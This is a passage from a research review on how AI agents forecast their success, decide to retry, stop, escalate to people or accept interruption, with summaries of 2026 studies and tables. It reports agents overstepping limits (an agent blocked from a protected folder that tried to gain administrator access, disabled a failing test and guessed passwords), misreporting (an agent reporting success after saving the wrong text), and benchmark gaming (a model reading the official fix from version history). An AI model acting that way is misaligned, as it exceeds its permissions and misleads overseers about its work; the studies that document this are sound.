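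### New tasks and revisions

Forecasts transfer reasonably well between similar tasks. Damani and colleagues found that a predictor trained on other maths problems did about as well on MATH as one trained on MATH itself. It still worked when they changed how randomly the model chose its words. Manvi, Singh and Ermon trained their restart forecast on chat prompts, and it still saved samples on grade-school maths.

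Predictions become less reliable when new problems differ more from the training problems. The probes of Zhang and colleagues transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but on harder competition problems their calibration error rose to at least 0.25. For one model, probes trained on maths had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.63 on logic puzzles. Damani and colleagues took their coding test problems from the official training set because the official test set had a very different mix of difficulty, so their savings in computation on code may not hold for problems unlike those used in training. Re-FORC and ZIP-RC have results only for maths. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each game, and a live test on an online-shopping task was inconclusive because the agents rarely succeeded.

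Changing the model probably hurts these forecasters as much as changing the task. Most learned from the successes and failures of one model, and a problem that model can't solve may be easy for its successor. Even the same model can become less predictable when it reasons for longer, as GPT-OSS-20B did.

There is much less reason to trust the forecasts for revision, because the predictors were trained on fresh attempts or uninterrupted reasoning, not on models reworking a finished answer. Damani and colleagues mention rounds of self-critique as a possible use of their method, but they tested only extra samples and the choice between a procedure that uses less computation and one that uses more. Their formula can't represent harm, because an extra sample never replaces a right answer with a wrong one when a checker picks the best. A revision can make that replacement, and seeing an earlier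 draft also changes a model's chance of success, as the experiments on contextual drag showed.

Re-FORC comes closest to forecasting self-correction, because the model continues from its earlier reasoning and the training targets include cases where a right answer becomes wrong. But the model isn't prompted to look for mistakes. The training method of Manvi, Singh and Ermon would be easy to adapt to prompted self-correction. A developer could pair each initial answer with its revision, label the revision as better, worse or unchanged, and train the model to predict the label from the initial answer. The labels would apply only to the revision prompt used, since changing the prompt changes both the recovery rate and the harm rate.

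## Whether agents act on what they know about their chances

Even a well-trained forecast changes nothing until the model or the software around it acts on the forecast. Psychologists distinguish the ability to judge one's own knowledge, called *monitoring*, from the ability to change what one does as a result, called *control*. For example, someone who can't recall an actor's name may sense that it will come back to them (monitoring) and decide to keep trying instead of looking it up (control). Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens set out this framework for human memory in 1990.

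Researchers measure a model's monitoring by comparing its judgements with the facts, using the same AUROC and calibration scores as for other forecasts. They measure control by checking whether its behaviour follows those judgements, for example whether it thinks longer, tries again or stops searching when its judgements favour doing so. A model has excellent monitoring but no control if it reports 90% confidence on every problem it gets right and 20% on every problem it gets wrong, yet makes exactly one attempt at each.

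### Confidence and effort

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, tested whether nine models could judge their chances of success and act on those judgments, using 100 problems involving text, code and images. Each model rated its chances before solving a problem, without doing any calculation, and rated its answer afterwards. Accuracy was generally higher on problems with high ratings, but the length of the models' reasoning didn't consistently follow the ratings. Claude models mostly wrote less when they were confident, which might reflect good control of effort, while several open models wrote more.

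Reasoning length is a crude measure of whether a model acts on its estimated chance of success. A hard problem may need more steps whatever that estimate is, and stopping early can be the right decision when the model can't solve the problem.

Cao and colleagues then moved the decision to retry into a program that runs Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each attempt, a small classifier combines the model's rating before solving the problem with its rating of the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They had trained the classifier on the 100 problems, whose answers they knew. In the version they analysed most closely, the program stops if the probability is at least 70% and otherwise asks for another attempt.

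The new attempt falls between a retry and a revision. The program shows the model its earlier answers, along with its rating of each and the reason it gave, and prompts it to try a different method. The program leaves out the earlier reasoning because it might lead the model back to the same mistake.

When there are several attempts, a separate judge reads the reasoning and answer from each, in random order, and must pick one. The judge doesn't see the ratings, because they barely differ between attempts at the same problem. Their standard deviation was typically 0.05 within a problem, compared with 0.27 across problems. In a test on 100 questions, picking the highest-rated of four attempts got 44% right, the same as making one attempt. Like many of the trained predictors described earlier, the ratings are much better at telling problems apart than at telling apart attempts at the same problem.

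The table compares the program with Self-Refine and other ways of using extra computation, on 1,859 questions from tests of expert knowledge, programming and visual reasoning. Budget forcing adds a word such as "Wait" when the model is about to finish, so that it keeps reasoning. Two other methods each generate four independent attempts. In one, a reward model picks an attempt, and in the other, a language model reads all four and gives a final answer.

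| Method | Accuracy | At least one attempt right | Average attempts | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 48.3% | – | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, reward model picks | 49.8% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model decides | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Stopping rule based on confidence | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

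Compared with a single attempt, each additional right answer cost about $5.70 with the stopping rule, $4 with Self-Refine and $21 with four attempts and a language model. Although Self-Refine cost the least per additional right answer, it found only half as many as the stopping rule.

The classifier predicts the risk of failure rather than the gain, but here the gains were larger where the risk was higher. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on problems where Claude gave its first answer a low rating and from 36% to 55% where the rating was medium, but fell from 67% to 64% where it was high.

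It is less clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right problems to retry. In the 100-question test, the full program scored 47.0%, about one question more than a version that made the same average number of attempts but retried at random (45.7%). The ratings did help the program recognise right answers. When it stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when stopping was random. But most of the gain in accuracy could have come from the extra attempts and the judge.

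### Searching after the results turn useless

An agent using a search tool has to judge the search results as well as its own answers. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 uses a broken search tool to answer a question involving someone called Barlow. The model calls every result irrelevant, and at the sixth step it recalls that Barlow is in a band. But it keeps searching until it runs out of steps, and never answers.

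The researchers deliberately made the agent's search tool fail in some versions of the experiment. For each HotpotQA question, the agent had ten paragraphs to search and eight actions. A failed search returned a paragraph from another question. The tool always worked in one version and always failed in another. In three more, it failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered, and in the last it worked twice and then failed permanently. An agent that always gave up early would miss the recoveries, but never giving up would waste actions when the tool had failed permanently.

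After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect the run. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. But after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It answered only one of them when left alone, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer there.

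When asked to estimate their chances, two small models often kept searching even where their estimates favoured answering, which suggests that they don't search only because they expect it to pay off. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. The estimates were also inaccurate, as Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances of success if it answered at once and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its own.

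To find out what makes agents stop, it isn't enough to check whether they answer more often after many useless results. If a tool fails from the start, five useless results also mean that five steps have passed, so an agent that simply stops at a fixed time would appear to be responding to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answers, if every result so far seemed useless) − P(answers, if the latest seemed useless but an earlier one seemed useful)

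Suppose that after four results, an agent answers in 30% of runs where it judged all four useless, and in 10% of runs where it judged the fourth useless but an earlier one useful. Then Δ is +0.20, and the longer run of useless results seems to make the agent stop. If stopping depends only on how long the agent has run, Δ is zero. A negative Δ means that the agent answers more often when it has already found something useful, which can be reasonable.

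The table shows Δ for four open models without help and with six changes to the prompt or the software. The researchers didn't test the running count on Qwen3-32B.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Number of steps left | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
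| Number of steps left and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Instruction to stop after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | – |
| Software enforces the five-result rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Because a negative Δ does not necessarily indicate a problem, Zhang and colleagues also estimated the effect of each further useless result separately from the effect of earlier useful ones. When the three smaller models worked without help, each further useless result lowered their chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. Under the enforced rule, each one raised it by 15 to 17 points.

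The original prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, which partly explains why the models kept going. Once the prompt stated both, the smaller models did answer, but mostly on their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many searches with a failing tool, but got no more questions right. Doubling the limit didn't change the stopping point under the enforced rule, which leaves answering as the only option after five useless results in a row.

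The enforced rule raised average success across the six versions of the tool by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. But a model can sometimes score well without stopping for the right reason. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose from 19% to 24% with the enforced rule alone, compared with 33% with a stated limit alone and 38% with both. Its main weakness was answering too early, which the enforced rule alone doesn't prevent.

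Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions where the tool failed permanently, up from 11% with it off. But it answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions where the tool recovered after two failures. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in line with the evidence. Enforcing the rule still raised its success with a failing tool from 40% to 51%, though the gain across all six versions wasn't statistically significant.

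The threshold of five results suits these experiments, where a tool that recovers does so after at most three failures. If a tool recovers later, the rule can end the search just before the tool recovers. Real search tools also fail in subtler ways. When the false results came from paragraphs on the right topic, agents recognised them less often, but most still kept searching after judging five results useless.

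### Coding agents at an impasse

Coding agents show a similar pattern when something outside their control blocks a task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced twelve kinds of problem, such as a source folder that the agent can't write to. Some problems needed outside help, some prevented testing but not editing, and two cleared up after one or two failed calls. In a control condition, the reported bug didn't exist. Eight models made 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

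The researchers wrote a rule for each lasting problem that defines when the agent has seen enough to know what is wrong. For a protected folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. For a missing software package, it must have seen an import error and failed to install the package. For a lost connection to the computer running the code, it must have had three calls fail in a row, because the temporary version of the fault ends after two. These rules don't prove that no other repair exists, so a few more attempts after that point aren't necessarily a mistake.

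The rules distinguish two errors that leave the task unsolved. An agent gives up too early if it stops before it has enough evidence or before retrying after a temporary fault, and it persists too long if it keeps going long after the evidence shows that it needs help.

Persisting too long was far more common. When tasks needed outside help, agents collected enough evidence to tell that they needed it in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then averaged another 39 tool calls, and about a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had an edit refused, found that another user owned the files and failed to change their permissions within five steps. It then kept trying to write to them, tried to gain administrator access and disabled a failing test. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected in such runs, such as guessing a password, came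 after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help.

Coding skill doesn't explain the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, which solved the most tasks without a blocker, made about 11 further calls and never reached the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 made 66 to 68 further calls and reached the limit in about nine out of ten runs. But Qwen3-Coder 30B, which solved the fewest unblocked tasks, made only 15. When the connection was lost early, neither Kimi nor Haiku could restore it. Kimi mostly retried the same calls (79% of those after sufficient evidence exactly repeated an earlier one), while Haiku mostly tried new ones (6% were exact repeats).

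Giving agents an explicit option to ask a person for help cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%, but it also led a few runs to end too early. In 10 of 816 runs with a temporary connection fault, the agent asked for help and submitted no patch, though the connection would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these 10 runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models that persisted least. Pushing agents to stop, whatever the fault, can therefore lead them to quit too early instead of persisting too long.

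In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether software could make the retries itself. Qwen3-Coder 30B worked on up to 102 new tasks under six conditions. After a failed Git command or a lost connection, the software waited a second or two and tried again, at most twice. It repeated only harmless queries, and in other cases it only checked whether the computer responded. Success didn't change significantly under any of the conditions. When the connection fault was temporary, the agent recovered in all 102 runs without automatic retries, so they had nothing to fix. When the loss was permanent, both retries failed in all 101 runs where the software made them. The agent then seemed more likely to honestly submit its unfinished work as untested (91 of 102 runs, up from 77), but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

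### Repeating a strategy after diagnosing its failure

Agents face a different decision when the task is still solvable but their usual method no longer works. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that an agent could solve and changed something its solution relied on, such as write access to a directory. They kept the instructions and the test for success the same. Across seven models, average success on the main set of tasks fell from 84% to 53%.

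One task was to recover lost edits to a website, including a biography that should mention Stanford. The researchers had set up Git, which tracks versions of files, so that it reused an earlier decision, kept the old biography and marked the conflict as resolved. In two runs, Kimi-2.6 noticed that Git had kept the old text. It fetched the right version in one run, but in the other it accepted that the conflict was resolved, saved the old biography and reported success.

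Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the runs. An agent *diagnosed* the change if it identified what was different well enough to respond. The table shows what agents did in the step after a diagnosis and how many runs repeated a failed strategy at any point, either exactly or with superficial variations.

| Model | Success on changed tasks | Runs with a repeated failure | Fixed the problem right after diagnosis | Repeated the failed strategy right after diagnosis |
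| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-2.6 | 74.7% | 18.1% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.5% | 9.8% | 71% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.2% | 17.4% | 47% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.9% | 15.2% | 57% | 11% |
| Grok-4.20 | 35.5% | 40.7% | 31% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.4% | 27.8% | 30% | 10% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23.6% | 28.1% | 27% | 17% |

The weaker models were two to four times as likely as the three strongest to repeat a strategy just after working out why it had failed, though they did so after fewer than one diagnosis in five. After repeating a strategy once, GPT-5.4-mini repeated it again in the next step 50% of the time, compared with 6% for Kimi-2.6.

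Much of the difficulty was in working out what had changed, before the models could act on it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both noticed something unexpected in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 79% and Grok in only 55%. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, the models recovered 72% of their lost success on average. A failure of control alone does not easily explain this, since models that knew about the change usually acted on it.

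The labels also make it hard to tell an agent that changed its approach and failed from one that never changed its approach, because a step counted as a fix only if it overcame the obstacle. GPT-5.5 had each run's outcome when it labelled the steps, which might have influenced its labels.

### Supplying the missing step

If agents don't turn their judgements into decisions, a developer can give them the quantities that the decision depends on. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, told agents both the cost of gathering more information and the relevant probabilities. In one task, the agent could answer a factual question from memory or search first. A right answer was worth 1 without a search and γ with one, where γ is less than 1. The best rule is therefore:

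search if γ × P(right after searching) ≥ P(right from memory)

If a search leads to a right answer 70% of the time and γ is 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.56, so the agent should search when its chance of being right without searching is at most 56%. The model's raw confidence would have made this rule unreliable, because its average calibration error was 0.62. Ding and colleagues used past outcomes to adjust the confidence ratings, which cut the error to 0.03, and put the adjusted ratings in the prompt. They used the same post-search success rate for every question, so the rule couldn't account for questions where a search was unlikely to help.

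In a second task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could run code straight away or first check details such as which character separated the columns, and either choice reduced the final reward. A small predictor estimated the format from the file's name. Its top guess was right about 67% of the time, the highest accuracy possible because the researchers had assigned formats partly at random.

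Ding and colleagues report that agents given these probabilities adapted their choices to the situation and balanced cost and success better than agents without them. The advantage remained after both groups were trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach agents to adapt their choices as well.

In a version of the Pandora's box puzzle, one box holds a prize, and each check of a box multiplies the prize's value by γ. The paper's rule is to guess once a box's probability exceeds γ and otherwise check the likeliest box. The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B could follow this rule when given the probabilities, so arithmetic wasn't the obstacle. The rule isn't always best, though. With three equally likely boxes and γ at 0.4, following it means checking first, which earns 0.27 on average, while guessing at once earns 0.33.

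Telling a model about its own abilities in the prompt isn't always enough. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) measured how accurately 16 models answered questions in eight subject areas, then gave them two-part tasks in which each part needed skills from a different area. The models could use tools or decline a part. Wang counted how often a model attempted a part in one of its weak areas without tools and got it wrong.

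This happened in 60.0% of cases when the models had no information about themselves. Showing them their own scores did not significantly reduce the rate. It fell to 14.3% only when an outside system enforced limits based on those scores. Declining a part or passing it to a tool never counted as a failure, so a system that refused everything would have scored 0%. The result therefore shows that the outside system prevented confident mistakes, but not that it got more tasks done. The limits were also based on measured scores, so the result is little evidence of how useful the models' own confidence would have been.

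Differences between the experiments' prompts may explain the conflicting results. Wang gave models their average accuracy in whole subject areas, while Ding and colleagues gave agents probabilities for the case at hand and the cost of each action. Zhang and colleagues stated a price per search but not the chance that another search would help. An agent needs both the chance of success and the cost to work out whether continuing is worthwhile.

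Training can also make a model more likely to act on its diagnosis. After Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary command-line tasks, it solved 11% of the changed tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half, it solved 29%. It solved 38% when it also had to label the purpose of each command during training, for example as diagnosing a problem or revising its approach.

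Rewarding the desired behaviour directly was less successful. In one version of the training, the model earned extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure that it had labelled as diagnosed or under revision. After this training, it labelled a step as diagnosis or revision soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%. But the share of its commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%, and it solved only 25% of the changed tasks. The reward depended on the model's own labels and on which commands it ran, not on whether its diagnosis was right.

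## Interrupting an agent and handing a task over

Software that monitors an agent can also respond to a predicted failure by interrupting the agent or giving the task to someone else. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested interruption with a critic, a small model that reads an agent's work so far and estimates its chance of failure. They trained the critic on 7,636 steps from attempts at HotPotQA and GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that need web browsing and other tools. On tasks it hadn't seen, it predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94.

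When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software intervened. It either rolled back the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that the task might fail. Agents could take up to 15 actions, with at most three interventions. The table shows success without intervention and with the best of four variants (rollback or warning, with raw or calibrated forecasts).

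| Test | Model | No intervention | Best variant | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| AlfWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
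| AlfWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| AlfWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

Intervention helped only in AlfWorld, where the agents nearly always failed and so had few successes to lose. Even there, the gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.014) was close to the smallest the experiment could detect.

The break-even rule for revision also applies to interruptions. They raise the success rate only if the failure rate without them exceeds h / (r + h), where r is now the share of failing runs they rescue and h the share of successful runs they spoil. On one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, interruptions rescued 7 of Qwen's 42 failures (17%) and spoiled 11 of its 58 successes (19%). At those rates, they would have helped only if Qwen had failed more than 53% of the questions.

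Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating these rates before deployment by running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention. In their AlfWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of failures and spoiled 56% of successes. This put the threshold at 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted a gain on the full set of 202 tasks. The percentages are consistent with 16 successes in 150 runs, which would give the 56% a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 77%. At 77%, the threshold would have been 87%, just below the 89% failure rate. A pilot of this size can reveal a loss like MiniMax's, but it can't establish whether an intervention will help when the failure rate is this close to the threshold.

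The paper attributes the differences between models to their rates of rescue and harm, but its pooled counts don't fit the scores. It reports 58 rescues and 13 spoiled successes for GLM-4.7 across HotPotQA and GAIA, although no variant raised the model's score on either test.

### Why an accurate critic did harm

Interventions turned success into failure only in runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded in its first or second step. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without intervention, Qwen answered "gweilo" at once. After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling the question called for. MiniMax often got stuck in a loop of rollbacks and ran out of steps, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

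Letting the critic choose when to intervene made little difference. With rollbacks on HotPotQA, Qwen scored 51% when the critic chose and 49% when the software intervened equally often at random. It scored 53% when the software could intervene only after the fifth step. The critic's AUROC may also be inflated, because the 1,372 held-out examples came from only 21 tasks. Like the predictors that recognised hard issues rather than bad runs, the critic could score well by recognising hard tasks.

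If failures could be predicted perfectly, interrupting would do no harm, and the gain would equal the failure rate times the rescue rate. For Qwen on HotPotQA, that is 43% × 18%, or 7.7 points. The same calculation gave 4.7 points for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each task twice and picking a successful run whenever there was one would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively. This never disturbs a run in progress, but it needs a second full run and a perfect judge to choose between the two.

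### Errors that agents fix themselves

An interruption is also unnecessary if the agent is about to fix its own error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such recoveries in 1,259 records of agents using desktop software and websites. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents fixed 659 of 1,202 desktop errors (54.8%) and 66 of 201 web errors (32.8%) without help. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site. The two rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and the web records had no screenshots.

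Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest took 78 and 48. If software interrupts the agent after each of 100 desktop errors, about 55 of the interruptions are unnecessary because the agent would have fixed the error itself. If the software waits two steps, the agent will have fixed at least 27 of the errors, and it won't fix about 45 of the 73 that remain (62%). A short wait therefore avoids many unnecessary interruptions. The wait needs a limit, since stuck agents can continue for dozens of steps, and waiting is a bad idea before an irreversible action such as a payment.

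How long to wait before interrupting also depends on the agent. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 44%. Fixing only some errors may not be enough to complete the task. Agents completed the task in 60% of runs where they fixed every error, 18% where they fixed some and 21% where they fixed none. Easier tasks could explain part of that difference.

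Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to estimate whether an agent will fix an error it has just made. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the predictor caught 64% of the errors that the agent didn't fix, and 72% of its warnings were right. A language model asked the same question caught 57%, and 72% of its warnings were also right. They didn't test interventions, so the results don't show that stepping in would have fixed the remaining errors. An agent that can't fix an error alone may also fail after a warning, in which case someone else has to take over.

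### When to ask a person

Suppose an agent has a chance p of being right, and a person who takes over always gets the task right. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average, so the agent should escalate when:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of escalating

Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

escalate if p < 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

If an error costs $10 and asking a person costs $2, an agent should act on its own only when its chance of being right is above 80%. At exactly 80%, acting costs 0.2 × $10 = $2 on average, the same as asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimises the average cost if the agent's estimates are accurate, and that a constant bias in either direction raises that cost.

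Suppose a mistake costs $10 and asking for help costs $2, so an agent should act only if its chance of being right is above 80%. If its confidence is 90% but it is right only 70% of the time, it will act because the expected cost is $1, when the actual average is $3. It loses $1 per task compared with asking, or $1,000 over 1,000 tasks. An agent with 70% confidence that is right 90% of the time also loses $1 per task, because it asks for help it doesn't need. Errors in confidence do no harm if the agent's confidence and its actual accuracy are on the same side of the threshold. For example, an agent with 99% confidence that is right 85% of the time should still act.

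A calibrated agent can still ask the person for help more often than it needs to. If it corrects its estimated chance of success to 70% on every task, it always asks and pays $2 each time. But if its true chance is 95% on half the tasks and 45% on the rest, an agent that could tell the two groups apart would act on the first, at an average cost of $0.50, and ask about the second, at $2. Its overall average would be $1.25 per task.

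### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that people had already made: whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers rated a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. The model first predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. They also tried moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car, but the models nearly always passed these to a person. The prompt usually included a clue of known accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

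The researchers varied the clue's accuracy to estimate the point at which each model escalated half the time. This implied threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 91% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimate was above 100%, so they tended to escalate even when the clue was almost certain. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. By the cost rule, 53% is appropriate if an error is about twice as bad as asking, and 92% if it is more than twelve times as bad. The prompt didn't specify how bad either would be, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself, but a developer who swapped one model for another could greatly change how many cases reach a person.

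To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the clue and checked which clue accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. These estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual accuracy averaged 75 to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average (80% against an actual 78%), but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some groups of loan applications and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some groups of comments. The estimates are inferred from escalation rates, so anything else that makes a model escalate more without a clue would distort them.

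The researchers then told models that an error is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time with the original prompt, 64% when given this information, 62% when allowed to reason at length, and 79% with both changes. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the information, 73% with more reasoning, and 87% with both.

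Training on worked calculations helped even more. Qwen3.5-9B then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which the training had left out. The training taught it to apply the rule, by reading the accuracy from the clue and multiplying, but not to estimate its own chances. Without the clue, it invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time across all the cost ratios. At a ratio of four, where the threshold is close to those invented figures, it was right only 48 to 68% of the time.

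### Trying cheaply first

An outside check can replace the estimate. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the effort setting that many reasoning models offer, which controls how much they think. Their rule is to try each task at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. The average cost is then:

cost of a low-effort attempt + share that fail × cost of a high-effort attempt

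If low effort costs 30% as much as high effort and solves 60% of tasks, the rule costs 30% + 40% = 70% as much as always using high effort. If low effort instead costs 70% as much, the rule costs 110%. Real savings tend to be smaller than those calculated with this formula, because the tasks that fail are often the expensive ones.

The table shows results for three models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

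| Model | Always highest effort | Lowest effort, then highest | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 88.6% | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1% | 83.0% | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0% | 84.3% | −30.5% |

The other five models also solved more tasks, but only GPT-5.6 Terra did so at a lower cost (−4.8%). The remaining four cost 8 to 88% more. On 44 software issues from SWE-bench Pro, every model solved at least as many issues with the rule as with the highest effort alone, and the rule was cheaper for seven of the eight models, with a median saving of 15.5%.

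Part of the improvement comes from having two attempts, because a perfect check keeps every early success. Models solved some tasks at low effort that they failed at high effort, but many of these cases could be due to chance, since each model tried each agent task only once at each setting.

A flawed benchmark can also exaggerate the benefit of high effort. In the original SWE-bench Pro, the software's version history contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of issues at low effort and 75% at its highest effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at its highest effort fell from 77% to 59%. The SWE-bench Pro savings above come from this corrected version.

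The user's waiting time can matter more than the bill for running the model. Valuing that time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour raised the saving for GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench from 4.8% to 19.5%. This assumes the user does nothing else while the model works.

Models couldn't do without the check. When they chose an effort level from the task description instead, they did not consistently beat random choice. But many applications have no reliable check, and a weak one can miss errors. In *Resample or Reroute?* (Chen, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B wrote 1,520 short Python programs, of which 1,240 passed a basic set of tests. More thorough tests showed that 198 of those (16%) were wrong. A system that retried only after a failed basic test would have kept all 198.

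### Retrying or switching models

When a check rejects an answer, the next attempt can go to the same model or a different one. In Chen's experiment, when a program by Qwen2.5-7B failed the basic tests, switching to Qwen2.5-14B raised overall success by 2.9 points more than sampling the smaller model again (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 5.2). In another test, which started with the larger model, two selectors trained to predict whether to resample or switch for each program did no better than always switching.

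Such selectors have little useful training data, because only cases where the two choices lead to different outcomes show which is better. In a later experiment with 483 training tasks, Chen found that one choice did better in 23 cases and the other did better in 22. The plan required at least 25 of each, so Chen stopped before training a selector.

*RetryRoute* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws on far more failures, from over 30,000 edited images. Its system sends an image and an instruction to an editing model, and AI judges accept or reject the result. Across six models, a retry after a failure succeeded only 17 to 53% as often as a first attempt. This drop is expected when some requests are harder than others, as in the Beta model of retries.

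A simple rule is to choose the model with the lowest cost per success, given the failures so far:

cost per success = cost of an attempt / chance of success after those failures

On one set of requests, each attempt by a fast model took 15.7 seconds of computing, including the judging. A retry after one failure succeeded 14.3% of the time, which comes to 110 seconds per success. A slower model took 49.8 seconds and succeeded on 43.6% of the requests that the fast model had just failed, or 114 seconds per success. Retrying the fast model once was therefore slightly more efficient than switching to the slower one. A third attempt by the fast model took about twice as much computing per success as the second, so it was better to switch after two failures.

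Cui and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if one model's failure doesn't change the other models' chances of success. In their data it did change them, since the slower model succeeded on 73.3% of all requests in that set but on only 43.6% of those the fast model had failed. RetryRoute therefore estimates each model's chance of success for every combination of past failures and plans several attempts ahead, with the option of giving up.

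With the same average compute, RetryRoute's success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best of eleven earlier methods. A fixed sequence of models tuned on the same records achieved most of that gain without the planner, coming within about a point of RetryRoute in all eight comparisons. Planning helped more on busy servers, where it took queues into account. There, RetryRoute delivered 84 to 86% of edits within five minutes, compared with 77 to 81% for the fixed sequence. A simpler rule based on queue length nearly matched RetryRoute when tuned for the right load.

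Here too, edits accepted after a failure were less trustworthy. A second AI judge agreed with only 51 to 75% of them, compared with 84 to 93% of those accepted on the first attempt.

### Handing over before the answer is finished

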